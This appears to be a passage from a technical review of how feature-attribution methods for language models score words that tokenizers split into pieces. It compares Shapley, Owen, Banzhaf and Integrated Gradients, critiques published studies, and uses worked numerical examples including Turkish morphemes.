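Hong and colleagues suggest that a high score on one piece can mean that the piece triggers the model's memory of the full word. "Catal" is a plausible trigger, since few words begin with it, while many place names end in "onia". The pieces might also carry overlapping information, so that "onia" would be informative by itself but add little once the model has "Catal". Or the model might need both pieces equally, and DePass might divide the credit unevenly.

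DePass could do this in two ways. Like DAVE, it treats attention weights as fixed, so "onia" gets no credit for making its position attend to "Catal", even if it does this in the way that "iens" attends to "sap" in GPT-2. DePass also uses a softmax to divide the output of each feed-forward neuron among the tokens. If "Catal" adds 3 to a neuron's input and "onia" adds 2, they get shares in the ratio $e^3 : e^2$, or 73 and 27 per cent, even if the neuron needs both tokens to activate. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is a heuristic, but keep it because it beat two alternatives in deletion tests. That is a good reason to trust it for ranking tokens, but not for splitting credit within a word.

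An analyst could test which explanation is right by running the model with both pieces, each piece alone, and neither. The analyst should replace each missing piece with a neutral token after tokenization, so that the other tokens stay the same. The outputs below are invented to show what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Neither | "Catal" only | "onia" only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
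| "Catal" identifies the word | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The pieces overlap | 0 | 7 | 5 | 7 | −5 |
| The model needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The last column is the output with both pieces, minus the outputs with each piece alone, plus the output with neither. Real results would probably fall between the rows, and the neutral token might have its own effects, so a second test could swap in pieces that form other names. Catalina is an island off California, and Patagonia is in South America. If the tokenizer splits these names in the same places, each swap changes one piece and the correct continent. If the model answers correctly for Catalina, it can't be relying on "Catal" alone.

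Which piece of a word gets the most credit probably varies from word to word. In Hong and colleagues' other example, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the first piece, "Daniel", scores −0.01 and "le" scores 1.31. "Daniel" is common in many languages, and "le" turns it into a French woman's name. In the surname, the middle of the three pieces scores highest (2.00, 2.69 and 1.36). These are only two prompts, but they show that the first piece doesn't always get the most credit.

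An analyst who only wants to know how much the name matters can avoid the question by treating the name as one unit from the start, which gives "Catalonia" a score of 6.38.

### When both pieces are needed

A list of single scores leaves out the interaction shown in the table's last column. For example, one model might output 7 if both pieces are present and 0 otherwise, while another adds 3.5 for each piece. Each piece has a Shapley value of 3.5 in both models, but removing one piece lowers the output to 0 in the first model and only to 3.5 in the second. The interaction score, however, is 7 for the first model and 0 for the second.

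Per-word scores can even have a misleading sign. *SPEX* (Kang et al., 2025) points out that methods with one score per word can attribute positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails", because they miss the interaction between the two. Suppose "never" alone lowers a sentiment score by 1, "fails" alone lowers it by 2, and "never fails" raises it by 2. The Shapley values are then +1.5 for "never" and +0.5 for "fails". Both are positive, although each word alone lowers the score. The interaction is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, which correctly attributes the praise to the combination.

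Interactions are hard to find because there are so many combinations of features to check. With 100 features, there are about 75 million possible groups of five. SPEX relies on the observation that only a few interactions matter much, and finds them with about 20,000 runs of the model. It can handle around 1,000 features, whereas an earlier benchmark for interaction scores stopped at 20.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs by a further factor of about ten. The method hides random sets of features, records the model's output each time, trains a set of decision trees to predict that output, and extracts the interactions from the trees. This works well because important interactions tend to be nested. If a group of three words matters, the pairs inside it usually matter too. In the two tasks the paper checked, more than 80 per cent of the groups formed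 by removing one feature from an important interaction were also among the most important interactions.

On four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output roughly 15 to 25 per cent better than LASSO, a linear method with one weight per feature. LASSO's accuracy levelled off as the number of runs increased, while ProxySPEX kept improving. This is strong evidence that interactions matter in these models, at least when parts of the input are hidden at random. ProxySPEX still needs many runs. In the most thorough setting, a review of 256 words takes 8 × 256 × 8 = 16,384 runs.

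The ProxySPEX experiments used words, sentences and image patches as features, never pieces of a word. The method accepts any unit, so an analyst could apply it to word pieces such as "Catal" and "onia", but the results so far don't show how strongly such pieces interact.

### Comparing token, pair and span explanations

A high interaction score indicates that a combination matters, but that doesn't mean people should be shown pairs or spans instead of single tokens. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares all three on two tasks in which a model relates two texts, such as a claim and its evidence. Pair explanations score a token in one text together with a token in the other, and span explanations do the same for phrases. Two models, two datasets and three ways of computing the scores gave twelve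 comparisons for each measure.

| Measure | Result over twelve comparisons |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness: does removing the chosen tokens change the prediction? | Tokens best in 7, pairs in 5 |
| Sufficiency: do the chosen tokens preserve the prediction? | Spans best in 7, tokens in 3 |
| Simulatability: does the explanation help a second model to predict the first one's output? | Spans best in 9 |

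Token explanations were more faithful on comprehensiveness, but span explanations were more faithful on sufficiency. This makes sense because a phrase includes words the model doesn't need. Removing the phrase wastes some deletions on those words, but keeping it leaves the model with more coherent text. Pairs and spans also agreed better with human annotations than tokens did.

To make the comparison fair, Sun and colleagues removed or kept the same number of tokens for each type of explanation. To do this, they flattened the pairs and spans into lists of tokens, which discarded the information about which tokens interact. The comprehensiveness result therefore shows that single-token scores were often better for picking tokens to delete, not that interactions are unimportant. Butler and colleagues used the interaction values themselves to choose which features to remove, and their choices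 changed the output more than LASSO's did.

Any errors in the token-pair scores also carry over to the span scores, because Sun and colleagues computed the span scores by clustering the token pairs and averaging the scores within each pair of spans. A method that scored spans directly might be more faithful.

### Spans in circuit discovery

Names of different lengths also complicate the search for circuits, the smallest parts of a model's network that can carry out a given task. Researchers find a circuit by scoring the connections between the model's components, usually over many example sentences. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding up a connection's scores over all token positions can hide its importance, since a score of +100 at one position and −100 at another add up to zero. A connection with small scores at many positions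 can also outrank one that is crucial at a single position.

On a task where GPT-2 small has to choose the correct name from two, rankings of connections made with and without this cancellation disagreed on 17.1 per cent of the top 1 per cent of connections. Rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the data disagreed on only 3.9 per cent.

Scoring each position separately solves the problem if every sentence has the same length and structure. When sentences vary, Haklay and colleagues use a schema, which divides each example into spans with fixed roles. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject is "war". In another example the subject is "Black Plague", and the schema treats the whole name as one position. To score a connection between two spans, they sum its scores over all the tokens in those spans, then average over the examples. The resulting circuits had a better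 balance of size and faithfulness than circuits that ignored position.

Spans suit names because a name's role in the sentence doesn't depend on how many tokens it takes. But scores can still cancel within a span when they are summed. If a connection scores +3 at "Black" and −3 at "Plague", the span's score is zero. The sum also combines the position where "Black" enters the model with the position where the full name is stored. To see how the model assembles the name, a researcher needs the scores for the separate tokens.

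## Whether the scores of pieces add up to the score of the whole

With the same model and prompt, the scores that DePass gave "Catal" and "onia" add up to 7.43, but "Catalonia" scored 6.38 as one unit.

If an attribution method is complete, it is legitimate to add up its token scores into word scores, because the word totals add up to the same amount as the token scores. MAFEX, which sums token scores by morpheme, can rely on this. But a word's total may differ from the score the method would have given the word as one unit. Completeness doesn't rule this out, because it fixes only the sum over all words, so one word's share can grow while another's shrinks.

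### A word in three pieces

Suppose a sentiment model outputs 1 for the phrase "not disappointing" and 0 if any part of it is missing. If each word is one token, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the tokenizer instead splits "disappointing" into "dis", "appoint" and "ing", each of the four tokens has a value of 1/4. The total for "disappointing" rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and the value for "not" falls from 1/2 to 1/4, although the phrase and the output are the same.

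In every order, the output rises only when the last unit is added, so the last unit gets all the credit. "Not" comes last in half of the orders when there are two units, but in only a quarter when there are four.

Splitting a word can also lower its total score. Suppose a review contains "great" and "unforgettable", and either word is enough for an output of 1. As single tokens, they get 1/2 each. If "unforgettable" is split into three pieces and counts only when all three are present, "great" gets the credit unless it is added last, so its score rises to 3/4 and the three pieces share the remaining 1/4.

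### Which interactions cause the difference

Both results follow from the way the Shapley value divides interactions. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, write the output for a set of units $S$ as a sum of terms, one for each subset $T$:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} \Delta(T) \qquad\qquad \phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\Delta(T)}{|T|}$$

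The term $\Delta(T)$ is what the units in $T$ contribute jointly, beyond what their smaller subsets already contribute. For "not disappointing", the only non-zero term is 1, for the set of all four tokens. The review has three non-zero terms: +1 for "great", +1 for the three pieces of "unforgettable" as a set, and −1 for the set of all four tokens, because having both words adds nothing to having one. The Shapley value divides each term equally among its units, as the second formula shows.

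Take an interaction among $t$ units, of which $q$ belong to one word. Adding up the pieces gives the word $q/t$ of the interaction. If the analyst merges the word into one unit first, only $t - q + 1$ units remain and the word gets one share. The difference is

$$\frac{q}{t} - \frac{1}{t-q+1} = \frac{(q-1)(t-q)}{t\,(t-q+1)}$$

For "disappointing", with $t = 4$ and $q = 3$, the difference is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4. The difference is zero if the interaction lies entirely inside the word ($q = t$), so regrouping changes totals only through interactions that cross a word boundary. It is also zero if only one piece of the word takes part ($q = 1$). Positive interactions that cross the boundary make the sum of the piece scores larger than the score of the merged word, and negative ones make it smaller.

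Interactions between two units therefore don't stop the scores from adding up. Kępczyński and Skibski show that in games where all value comes from pairs, a merged group always scores the same as its members added together. Language models are unlikely to have only pairwise interactions. If the early layers assemble a word from its pieces and a later layer combines it with "not", the interaction involves at least three tokens.

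The formula above merges one word and leaves all other tokens separate. *The Shapley group value* (2014) defines a group's score this way, which makes words hard to compare. Suppose the model needs every piece of a three-piece word and a two-piece word. Merging only the first word gives that word a score of 1/3, and merging only the second gives the second a score of 1/4. These scores come from two different calculations and don't add up to 1.

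If the analyst merges the pieces of every word at once, each word gets $1/g$ of an interaction that involves $g$ words, so both words in this example get 1/2. Adding up the scores of their pieces would have given 3/5 and 2/5. The sums would also have been 1/2 each if both words had two pieces, so the difference comes from the uneven split. Uneven splits are common because tokenizers tend to keep common words whole and cut up rare words and names. Where a model's output requires every piece, summed Shapley values will favour rare words simply because they have more pieces.

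### When adding up is safe

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the Shapley formula to groups of features, each of which is present or absent as a whole. This also saves a great deal of computing. With 50 features in five groups, the formula needs fewer terms by a factor of more than 10 trillion. They prove that a group's score equals the sum of its members' Shapley values if two conditions hold:

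1. The model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group: $f(x) = \sum_i f_{G_i}(x_{G_i})$.
2. The features in different groups are statistically independent.

Each group's score is then just what its own function adds to the prediction.

The second condition is needed because Jullum and colleagues define $v(S)$ as the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. If one feature helps to predict another, knowing the first changes the expected contribution of the second, which can create interactions even in an additive model. If the analyst instead replaces missing features with a fixed baseline, the first condition is enough.

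The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Jullum and colleagues say that real applications rarely meet them. A transformer doesn't meet the first, because attention multiplies information from one token by a weight that depends on other tokens.

They also measured the gap between the two kinds of score in simulations with ten features. When the features were independent, adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model produced no noticeable gap, as the rule for pairs predicts. Correlation between the groups widened the gap.

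They report a large gap for a model with terms such as $ab^2$, even with independent features, but the exact gap should be zero because each of these terms involves only two features. The most likely cause is sampling error. They estimated each $v(S)$ from 1,000 random samples, and mention that this keeps the measured gap from being exactly zero even where their theorem applies.

### Other ways to divide the credit

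The Owen value keeps word totals fixed and still gives every piece a score. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes it as a procedure in two steps: the groups first divide the output among themselves, and each group then divides its share among its members, with the Shapley value used both times. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, give the formula for a unit $j$ in group $B$, when there are $l$ groups in all:

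$$\mathrm{OW}_j = \sum_{T}\sum_{S} \frac{|T|!\,(l-|T|-1)!}{l!} \cdot \frac{|S|!\,(|B|-|S|-1)!}{|B|!} \big[v(Q \cup S \cup \{j\}) - v(Q \cup S)\big]$$

Here $T$ runs over sets of other groups, $Q$ contains all the units in those groups, and $S$ runs over sets of other units from $B$. For "dis", the bracket is non-zero only when "not" and the other two pieces are present. The first weight is then 1/2 and the second is 1/3, so "dis" gets 1/6. The scores of the three pieces add up to 1/2, which is the score the word gets as one unit.

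*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) calls this agreement the quotient game property and notes that the plain Shapley value lacks it. The drawback of the Owen value is that it gives "not" a score of 1/2 and "dis" a score of 1/6, although both are equally necessary to the output. On a heatmap of single tokens, every piece of a long word will look faint.

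Banzhaf values drop completeness instead. As Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*, define it, the Banzhaf value of a unit is the average change in output from adding it to every possible set of the other units, with all sets counting equally:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

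In the four-token example, "dis" matters in only one of the eight sets of other tokens, so it scores 1/8. The scores of the three pieces add up to 3/8, while the merged word scores 1/2.

Banzhaf values have a property called 2-efficiency, which means that when two units merge, the new unit's score is the sum of their scores. The sum may not hold for three or more units, because each merger can change the scores of the units left out of it. Merging "dis" and "appoint" gives a unit with a score of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, but it also raises the score of "ing" from 1/8 to 1/4, because the effect of "ing" now depends on only two other units being present. Merging "ing" as well gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, whereas the three original scores add up to 3/8.

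LIME's weights for the divided ball, which came from equally weighted random masks, were also Banzhaf values. That is why the ball's total fell.

Deleting one unit at a time gives the most extreme result. Removing any one of the three pieces of "disappointing" lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each piece scores 1 and the scores sum to 3.

| Method | Each piece | Sum of the pieces | Word as one unit | "not" when the word is split | "not" when the word is one unit |
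|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Owen | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Deleting one unit | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same question arises for a wide range of methods. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) shows that any method based on removing features amounts to a rule for dividing the value of a game. Analysts often rescale scores to add up to 1 before printing a heatmap. Rescaling the Banzhaf values in the table this way gives each of the four tokens 1/4, so the split word's total returns to 3/4.

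Karczmarz and colleagues found that Banzhaf and Shapley values rank features almost identically in models built from decision trees. On three datasets, it took on average only a single swap among the top ten features to turn one ranking into the other. Both methods scored the same features, so this doesn't show that the rankings would still agree if a feature were split into pieces.

Kępczyński and Skibski favour a different group score. They remove the members one by one and add up the Shapley value each has just before it is removed. The first piece of "disappointing" scores 1/4. After it is removed, the output is always 0, so the other two pieces score 0 and the word scores 1/4 in total.

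They motivate this with a game in which A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another. Summing and merging both give a score of 1 to the pair A and B and to the pair A and C. But removing A and C destroys both units, while removing A and B destroys only one. One-by-one removal reflects this difference by giving A and C a score of 1 and A and B a score of 1/2. It is therefore a sensible way to choose which tokens to delete together, but it is less suited to dividing credit between words because the word scores no longer add up to the output.

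All of these methods need someone to choose which tokens form a group. *Shapley Sets* instead gets the groups from the model. It puts features together if the model's function can't be split into a separate part for each. No interaction then crosses a group boundary, so summing is always safe. For "not disappointing", however, all four tokens would form one group with a score of 1, and the explanation wouldn't show how much "not" contributed.

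### Regrouping and retokenizing

Integrated Gradients avoids the problem of regrouping because it scores each coordinate of the embeddings separately, however the analyst groups them. For a fixed model, input, baseline and path, the word's total score is the same whether the analyst treats the word as one unit, three tokens or thousands of coordinates.

Chen and colleagues prove the stronger result that the group total also stays the same if someone replaces the features in a group with invertible linear combinations of them and adjusts the model to match. One of their examples is a credit model of the form $\sigma(-10 + x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $x_1$ counts payments up to three months late, $x_2$ counts payments more than three months late, and $x_3$ is another feature. For a customer with $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 40$ and $x_3 = 20$, and a baseline of zeros,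 either non-zero feature alone brings the output close to 1, so the Shapley value gives 1/2 to late payments and 1/2 to $x_3$.

Suppose the bank records the total number of late payments in place of $x_1$. Both payment columns contain 40, and each is enough by itself. The summed Shapley value for late payments rises to 2/3, even though the customer and the predictions haven't changed. Integrated Gradients gives late payments 0.8 in both versions, because they supply 80 of the 100 points that the features add inside the function.

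This invariance has limits. When Chen and colleagues replaced a company's retained earnings with the ratio of earnings to assets, the feature group's Integrated Gradients total changed from 0.58 to 0.49. The total changed because Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from the baseline to the input, and a straight path in the new features is curved in the old ones.

A total that stays the same under regrouping can also change in an unexpected direction. Chen and colleagues trained a credit model on public data and looked at a customer with several late payments. They then moved one of these payments from the category for 30 to 59 days late to the one for 60 to 89 days late. This made the customer's record worse, but the summed score for late payments fell under both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. The group's total under the Owen value didn't fall.

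The invariance does not extend to a change of tokenizer either. Suppose the model multiplies four inputs, $F = n\,p_1 p_2 p_3$, where $n$ is "not" and the others are the pieces of "disappointing". At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight path from all zeros to all ones, each derivative is $\alpha^3$. Integrating this over the path gives each input a score of 1/4, so the three pieces of the word total 3/4. If the model instead had one input for the whole word, $F = n\,w$, the word would get 1/2. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the general rule that Integrated Gradients divides a product of powers among the inputs in proportion to their exponents.

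Regrouping changes only which scores the analyst puts together, whereas retokenizing changes the model's inputs. Integrated Gradients gives the split word a score of 3/4 however the analyst groups the scores, but we can't tell from this what the word would have scored as a single token. In a real model, retokenizing may also change the output, and with it the total credit to divide.

The 3/4 also depends on the path. If an analyst raised the product $p_1p_2p_3$ evenly from 0 to 1, the word would get 1/2 even with four inputs. Standard Integrated Gradients instead raises each piece evenly, and in a real network nobody knows in advance which combination of the pieces to raise evenly.

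### Splitting an identity to earn more

People can exploit the same arithmetic when scores determine payments. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies markets that pay data providers according to how much their data improves a trained model. In its basic example, creating any value requires data from two providers, and each earns 1/2. If one provider splits its data between two accounts, and the model needs the data from both, three accounts share the payment equally and that provider earns 2/3.

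From this example they derive an impossibility result. No payment rule can give every reported account exactly its Shapley value and also guarantee that no provider gains by splitting into several accounts. If $n$ providers are all necessary and one splits into $k$ accounts, its income grows by a factor of

$$\frac{nk}{n+k-1}$$

For two providers and three accounts, the factor is 6/4. This raises the provider from 1/2 to 3/4, the same change as for "disappointing".

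The theorem is about payments, but the same arithmetic applies to tokens. Exact Shapley values for tokens can't guarantee that a word's total will stay the same if the word is split differently. The theorem doesn't rule out such a guarantee for the Owen value or groupShapley, because neither gives each token its ordinary Shapley value.

A data market may be unable to tell that two accounts belong to the same provider, but an analyst can usually see which tokens belong to the same word. Burnat and Davidson treat accounts with a common owner as one unit, which removes the gain from simple splitting if the market knows who owns each account. The equivalent for text is to score whole words. It is less clear how to handle names and phrases, because people may disagree about which tokens belong together.

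Their simulations also suggest that the worst case overstates the usual effect. With eight providers, the formula predicts that splitting into three accounts multiplies income by 2.4. In a simulated classification task, splitting multiplied income by 1.6 on average, probably because no single provider's data was indispensable. Summed word scores may likewise be less distorted in a real model than in the "not disappointing" example, where every piece is essential.

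Voting researchers had found the same pattern earlier. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) considers votes that need all $n$ voters to agree. If $k$ of them merge into a bloc, the bloc's share of power is $1/(n-k+1)$. With four voters, three of them hold a combined 3/4 of the power as separate voters but 1/2 as a bloc.

### Sum, mean or maximum

Analysts often turn token scores into word scores by taking the sum, mean or maximum. The choice matters most when words differ in length. The scores below are invented.

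| Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6, −0.5, 0 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.6 |

If the model simply adds up the effects of its tokens, the sum is the right score for a word. Removing the word in the second row would lower the output by 0.9, more than removing the single-token word in the first row, but the mean and the maximum both rank it lower. The mean also gives the third word a lower score because two of its pieces have no effect. The maximum leaves out the negative piece in the last row, so a word with almost no net effect ties with the third word for the highest score.

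Only summing the token scores within each word preserves completeness, but the sum isn't always the best guide to how words compare. In "not disappointing", every token has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the sum makes "disappointing", which has three tokens, three times as important as "not". The mean and the maximum correctly make the two words equal, but the word scores then add up to only 1/2, while the whole output is 1. Scoring each word as one unit from the start gives equal scores that add up to 1.

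Random errors also affect each rule differently. Suppose every token's true score is zero, and its measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. For a three-piece word, the error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}\,s \approx 1.7s$ in the sum and about $0.6s$ in the mean. A list of the highest-scoring words will therefore tend to include long words by chance if it uses sums, and single-token words if it uses means. Taking the maximum raises the scores of long words even on average, because the largest of three such errors averages about $0.85s$ above zero.

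The bias is stronger for methods that report only the size of an effect, such as the norm of a gradient. Their errors can't cancel, since no score is negative. If each irrelevant token scores 0.1, summing gives an irrelevant three-token word a score of 0.3 and an irrelevant one-token word a score of 0.1.

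## Words, morphemes or sentences as the unit of explanation

An analyst can score a word as one unit instead of adding up the scores of its pieces, and the two methods can give different results. To score whole units, the analyst has to choose what counts as a unit. The obvious choice is something that has meaning by itself, such as a word, a name or a sentence.

Words, morphemes and sentences are easier to read than tokens. BERT's tokenizer, for example, splits "ailments" into "ai", "lm" and "ents", and a reader cannot judge whether "lm" is a sensible basis for a medical classification.

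Meaningful units also allow more natural alterations of the text. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) discusses a prompt that introduces Dave, a lawyer in "Palm Coast, FL", and ends with "His personal interests include". A removal method that replaces only "Palm" creates a city that isn't in Florida, and the score then includes the effect of that oddity on the model's output. Replacing "Palm Coast" with another real city avoids this.

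Larger units also save computation. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, compared token and sentence explanations of text classifiers. Their film reviews averaged 232 words and ten sentences. Ten sentences have 1,024 subsets, fewer than the roughly 2,070 they sampled to estimate Shapley values, so the estimate can be almost exact. When they repeated the calculation ten times per review, the overlap between runs was 62 to 67 percentage points higher for the top quarter of sentences than for the top quarter of tokens. For Wikipedia articles, which averaged 117 sentences, the gain was only 12 to 36 points. The gain mostly vanished on all their datasets when they computed token scores first and added them up by sentence, so the stability seems to come from calculating over fewer units.

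### Choosing units by hand

Captum, an open-source library from Meta, lets analysts define their own units with a template. In the example about Dave, the template has five slots, for the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. Each slot also has a replacement, such as "Sarah" for "Dave" and "Seattle" for "Palm Coast". The method switches slots between the original and the replacement and records how the log probability of a chosen continuation changes. Miglani and colleagues report these Shapley values for three hobbies:

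| Unit | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

They point out that the male name and pronoun make golfing more likely and cooking less likely, which may reflect a bias. This pattern would be harder to see in a table of token scores.

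The template can still produce unnatural text. If the slots change independently, some prompts will mention "Seattle, FL", and others will begin with Dave and continue with "Her personal interests". Captum can tie the city to the state and the name to the pronoun, so that each pair changes together and gets one score. This makes the prompts more natural, but the analyst can no longer see that the name contributed about twice as much to golfing as the pronoun did. The words outside the slots never change, so they get no score.

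Miglani and colleagues also used whole examples as units. They put four labelled film reviews in a prompt and measured how each one affected the model's likelihood of calling a new, favourable review "Positive". All four had negative scores. The lowest, −0.28, went to "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", which was labelled Positive. A score for the whole example can't show whether its wording, label or format caused this surprising result.

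*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interactive tool in which people draw the groups themselves. The tool scores the groups and plots how the model's output changes as they are removed or restored in order of importance. In a user study, participants found explanations made with CafGa more useful than those from PartitionSHAP and MExGen, two methods that work without human input. This is good evidence that people like explanations in units they can adjust, but weak evidence that the units match what the model relied on, since people may prefer groups that fit their expectations. The removal plots provide some check on that match, although removing a larger group usually causes a larger drop, as with image regions of unequal size.

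The main argument against meaningful units is that they can combine a good reason with a bad one. Suppose a model that classifies hotel reviews has learned from unbalanced data that reviews mentioning Leeds are negative. It correctly classifies "Our room in Leeds was dirty" as negative, but because of the word "Leeds". A sentence explanation highlights the whole sentence, and a reader will naturally assume that the model responded to "dirty". Word scores would be less tidy but could reveal that the model relied on "Leeds".

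### MAFEX and Turkish morphemes

The argument for meaningful units is especially strong in Turkish, where one word can contain a stem and a long chain of suffixes. Tokenizers often ignore the boundaries between such parts, even in English, as with negative prefixes. Yağız and Horasan (2026), in *Beyond the Token*, propose MAFEX, which converts token scores into scores for morphemes, the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning.

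MAFEX first uses a morphological analyser to find the morphemes. It then builds a matrix $A$ with one row per morpheme and one column per token, where an entry is 1 if the token belongs to the morpheme and 0 otherwise. Every column contains exactly one 1. Multiplying the matrix by the Integrated Gradients scores of the tokens adds them up by morpheme. For "gelemedim" ("I could not come"), which the tokenizer splits into "gel", "e", "me" and "dim", invented token scores would give

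$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.40\\0.25\\0.25\\0.10\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.40\\0.50\\0.10\end{pmatrix}$$

The stem "gel" ("come") has the highest token score, but "eme", which expresses inability, has the highest morpheme score. Regrouping helps in this way when a tokenizer has split a morpheme in two.

In a further step, MAFEX masks each morpheme in turn, records how much the output falls, and mixes the two scores:

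$$S = 0.7\,A\phi_{\text{tok}} + 0.3\,\phi_{\text{mask}}$$

Yağız and Horasan prove that the matrix preserves completeness. The proof doesn't cover the final score $S$, because the masking scores aren't complete.

They tested MAFEX on 20 Turkish examples, each with one morpheme marked as the key to the prediction. The table shows the percentage of examples in which each method gave that morpheme the highest score. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and DeepLIFT passes relevance backwards through the network.

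| Model | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | DeepLIFT | Random grouping | MAFEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk | 10 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 90 |
| BERTurk-Sentiment | 45 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 95 |
| Cosmos-BERT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 95 |
| Kumru-2B | 0 | 35 | 35 | 55 | 85 |
| Average | 13.75 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 55 | 91.25 |

MAFEX raises the average from 13.75 to 91.25 per cent. Most of that gain is little evidence about morphemes, since putting tokens into random groups already raises the average to 55 per cent. Yağız and Horasan attribute the remaining 36.25 points to the correct morpheme boundaries, but the random control, by their definition, lacks MAFEX's masking step as well as the correct boundaries.

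| | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 55 | not reported |
| Morphemes | not reported | 91.25 |

Without the two missing results, readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from the boundaries. Masking a whole morpheme is a useful test by itself and might find many of the key morphemes without gradients. The paper also calls 0.7 the best weight for the gradient scores but doesn't mention using separate examples to choose it.

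The baselines also look odd. Yağız and Horasan estimate that a random choice of morpheme would be right 25 to 50 per cent of the time, yet SHAP was right in none of its 60 attempts on the first three models. One possible reason is that no single token can match a key morpheme that the tokenizer has split. Another is that markers such as the start-of-text token get the highest score, which is how Yağız and Horasan explain the zero for Integrated Gradients on Kumru-2B. A fairer baseline would ignore these markers and accept any token inside the key morpheme. The random control scored exactly 11 out of 20 on all four models, which would be a strange coincidence if it used each model's own token scores.

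Even a perfect result would mainly show that MAFEX's explanations are plausible, because the test checks whether they match a linguistic judgement about which morpheme matters. For "gözlükçü" ("optician"), MAFEX highlights the suffix that marks an occupation, while Integrated Gradients highlights "göz" ("eye"). A linguist could sensibly choose the suffix, but a model could well rely on "göz".

The matrix also can't separate two morphemes inside one token. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (Altinok, 2026) gives examples. One tokenizer splits "okudum" ("I read", past tense) into "oku" and "dum", and "dum" contains both the past tense and the first person. Another splits "evleriniz" ("your houses") into "evlerini" and "z", although its morphemes are "ev", "ler" and "iniz". MAFEX has to assign "evlerini" to just one of the three. If it assigns the token to "ev", the plural "ler" gets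 no token and "iniz" gets only the score of its last letter.

The first example in Yağız and Horasan's paper has the same limitation. Their tokenizer splits "yapamayacakmış" ("reportedly, he will not be able to do it") into "yap", "ama", "yacak" and "mış", with scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. MAFEX maps each token to its own morpheme, so multiplying by the matrix doesn't change the scores. The token "ama" expresses both ability and negation, but the diagram gives the whole 0.6 to negation.

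MAFEX is therefore a reasonable way to present scores when every morpheme consists of whole tokens, but the published test doesn't show that its scores are more faithful than token scores.

### Heatmaps from different Turkish tokenizers

A tokenizer that cuts words at morpheme boundaries would remove the problem with "dum", because each suffix would be an input unit with its own score. But using one would require training a new model. Altinok compared several kinds of Turkish tokenizer and concluded that morphology-aware ones give the clearest explanations for the parts of words that carry grammar. The study's heatmaps for WordPiece, which learns its pieces from frequency, show why clarity is hard to interpret.

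Altinok compares two heatmaps that explain a judgement about a sentence with the ungrammatical word "kullanmabilen". A tokenizer with a vocabulary of 2,000 pieces splits the word into "kullan", "ma", "bil" and "en", and one with 32,000 pieces splits it into "kullanma" and "bilen". Altinok finds the heatmap from the larger vocabulary sharper and easier to interpret, but its sharper peak may just result from having fewer pieces. If the word has a total score of 0.8 divided equally, four pieces get 0.2 each and two pieces get 0.4 each. The smaller vocabulary also separates the suffixes, which a reader would need to locate the grammatical error.

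Both models scored 0.0 on the test of grammatical acceptability, which uses a correlation measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A heatmap that singles out the ungrammatical word is therefore no evidence that the model recognized the error. Altinok also reports the same weights for three other tokenizer settings, each with its own trained model. Such exact agreement between separately trained models would be surprising.

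Another set of heatmaps combines Integrated Gradients scores for three grammatical tasks. Altinok describes them as showing the importance of case endings, possessives and the "inflectional chain" of the verb. But Altinok made them by adding up the scores of each word's pieces and dividing the total evenly among those pieces. This gives every piece of a word the same colour, so the maps can show differences between words but can't show that a suffix mattered more than its stem.

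To find out whether morpheme tokens improve explanations, researchers would need models of similar accuracy and a test that removes the same suffixes from each model's input.

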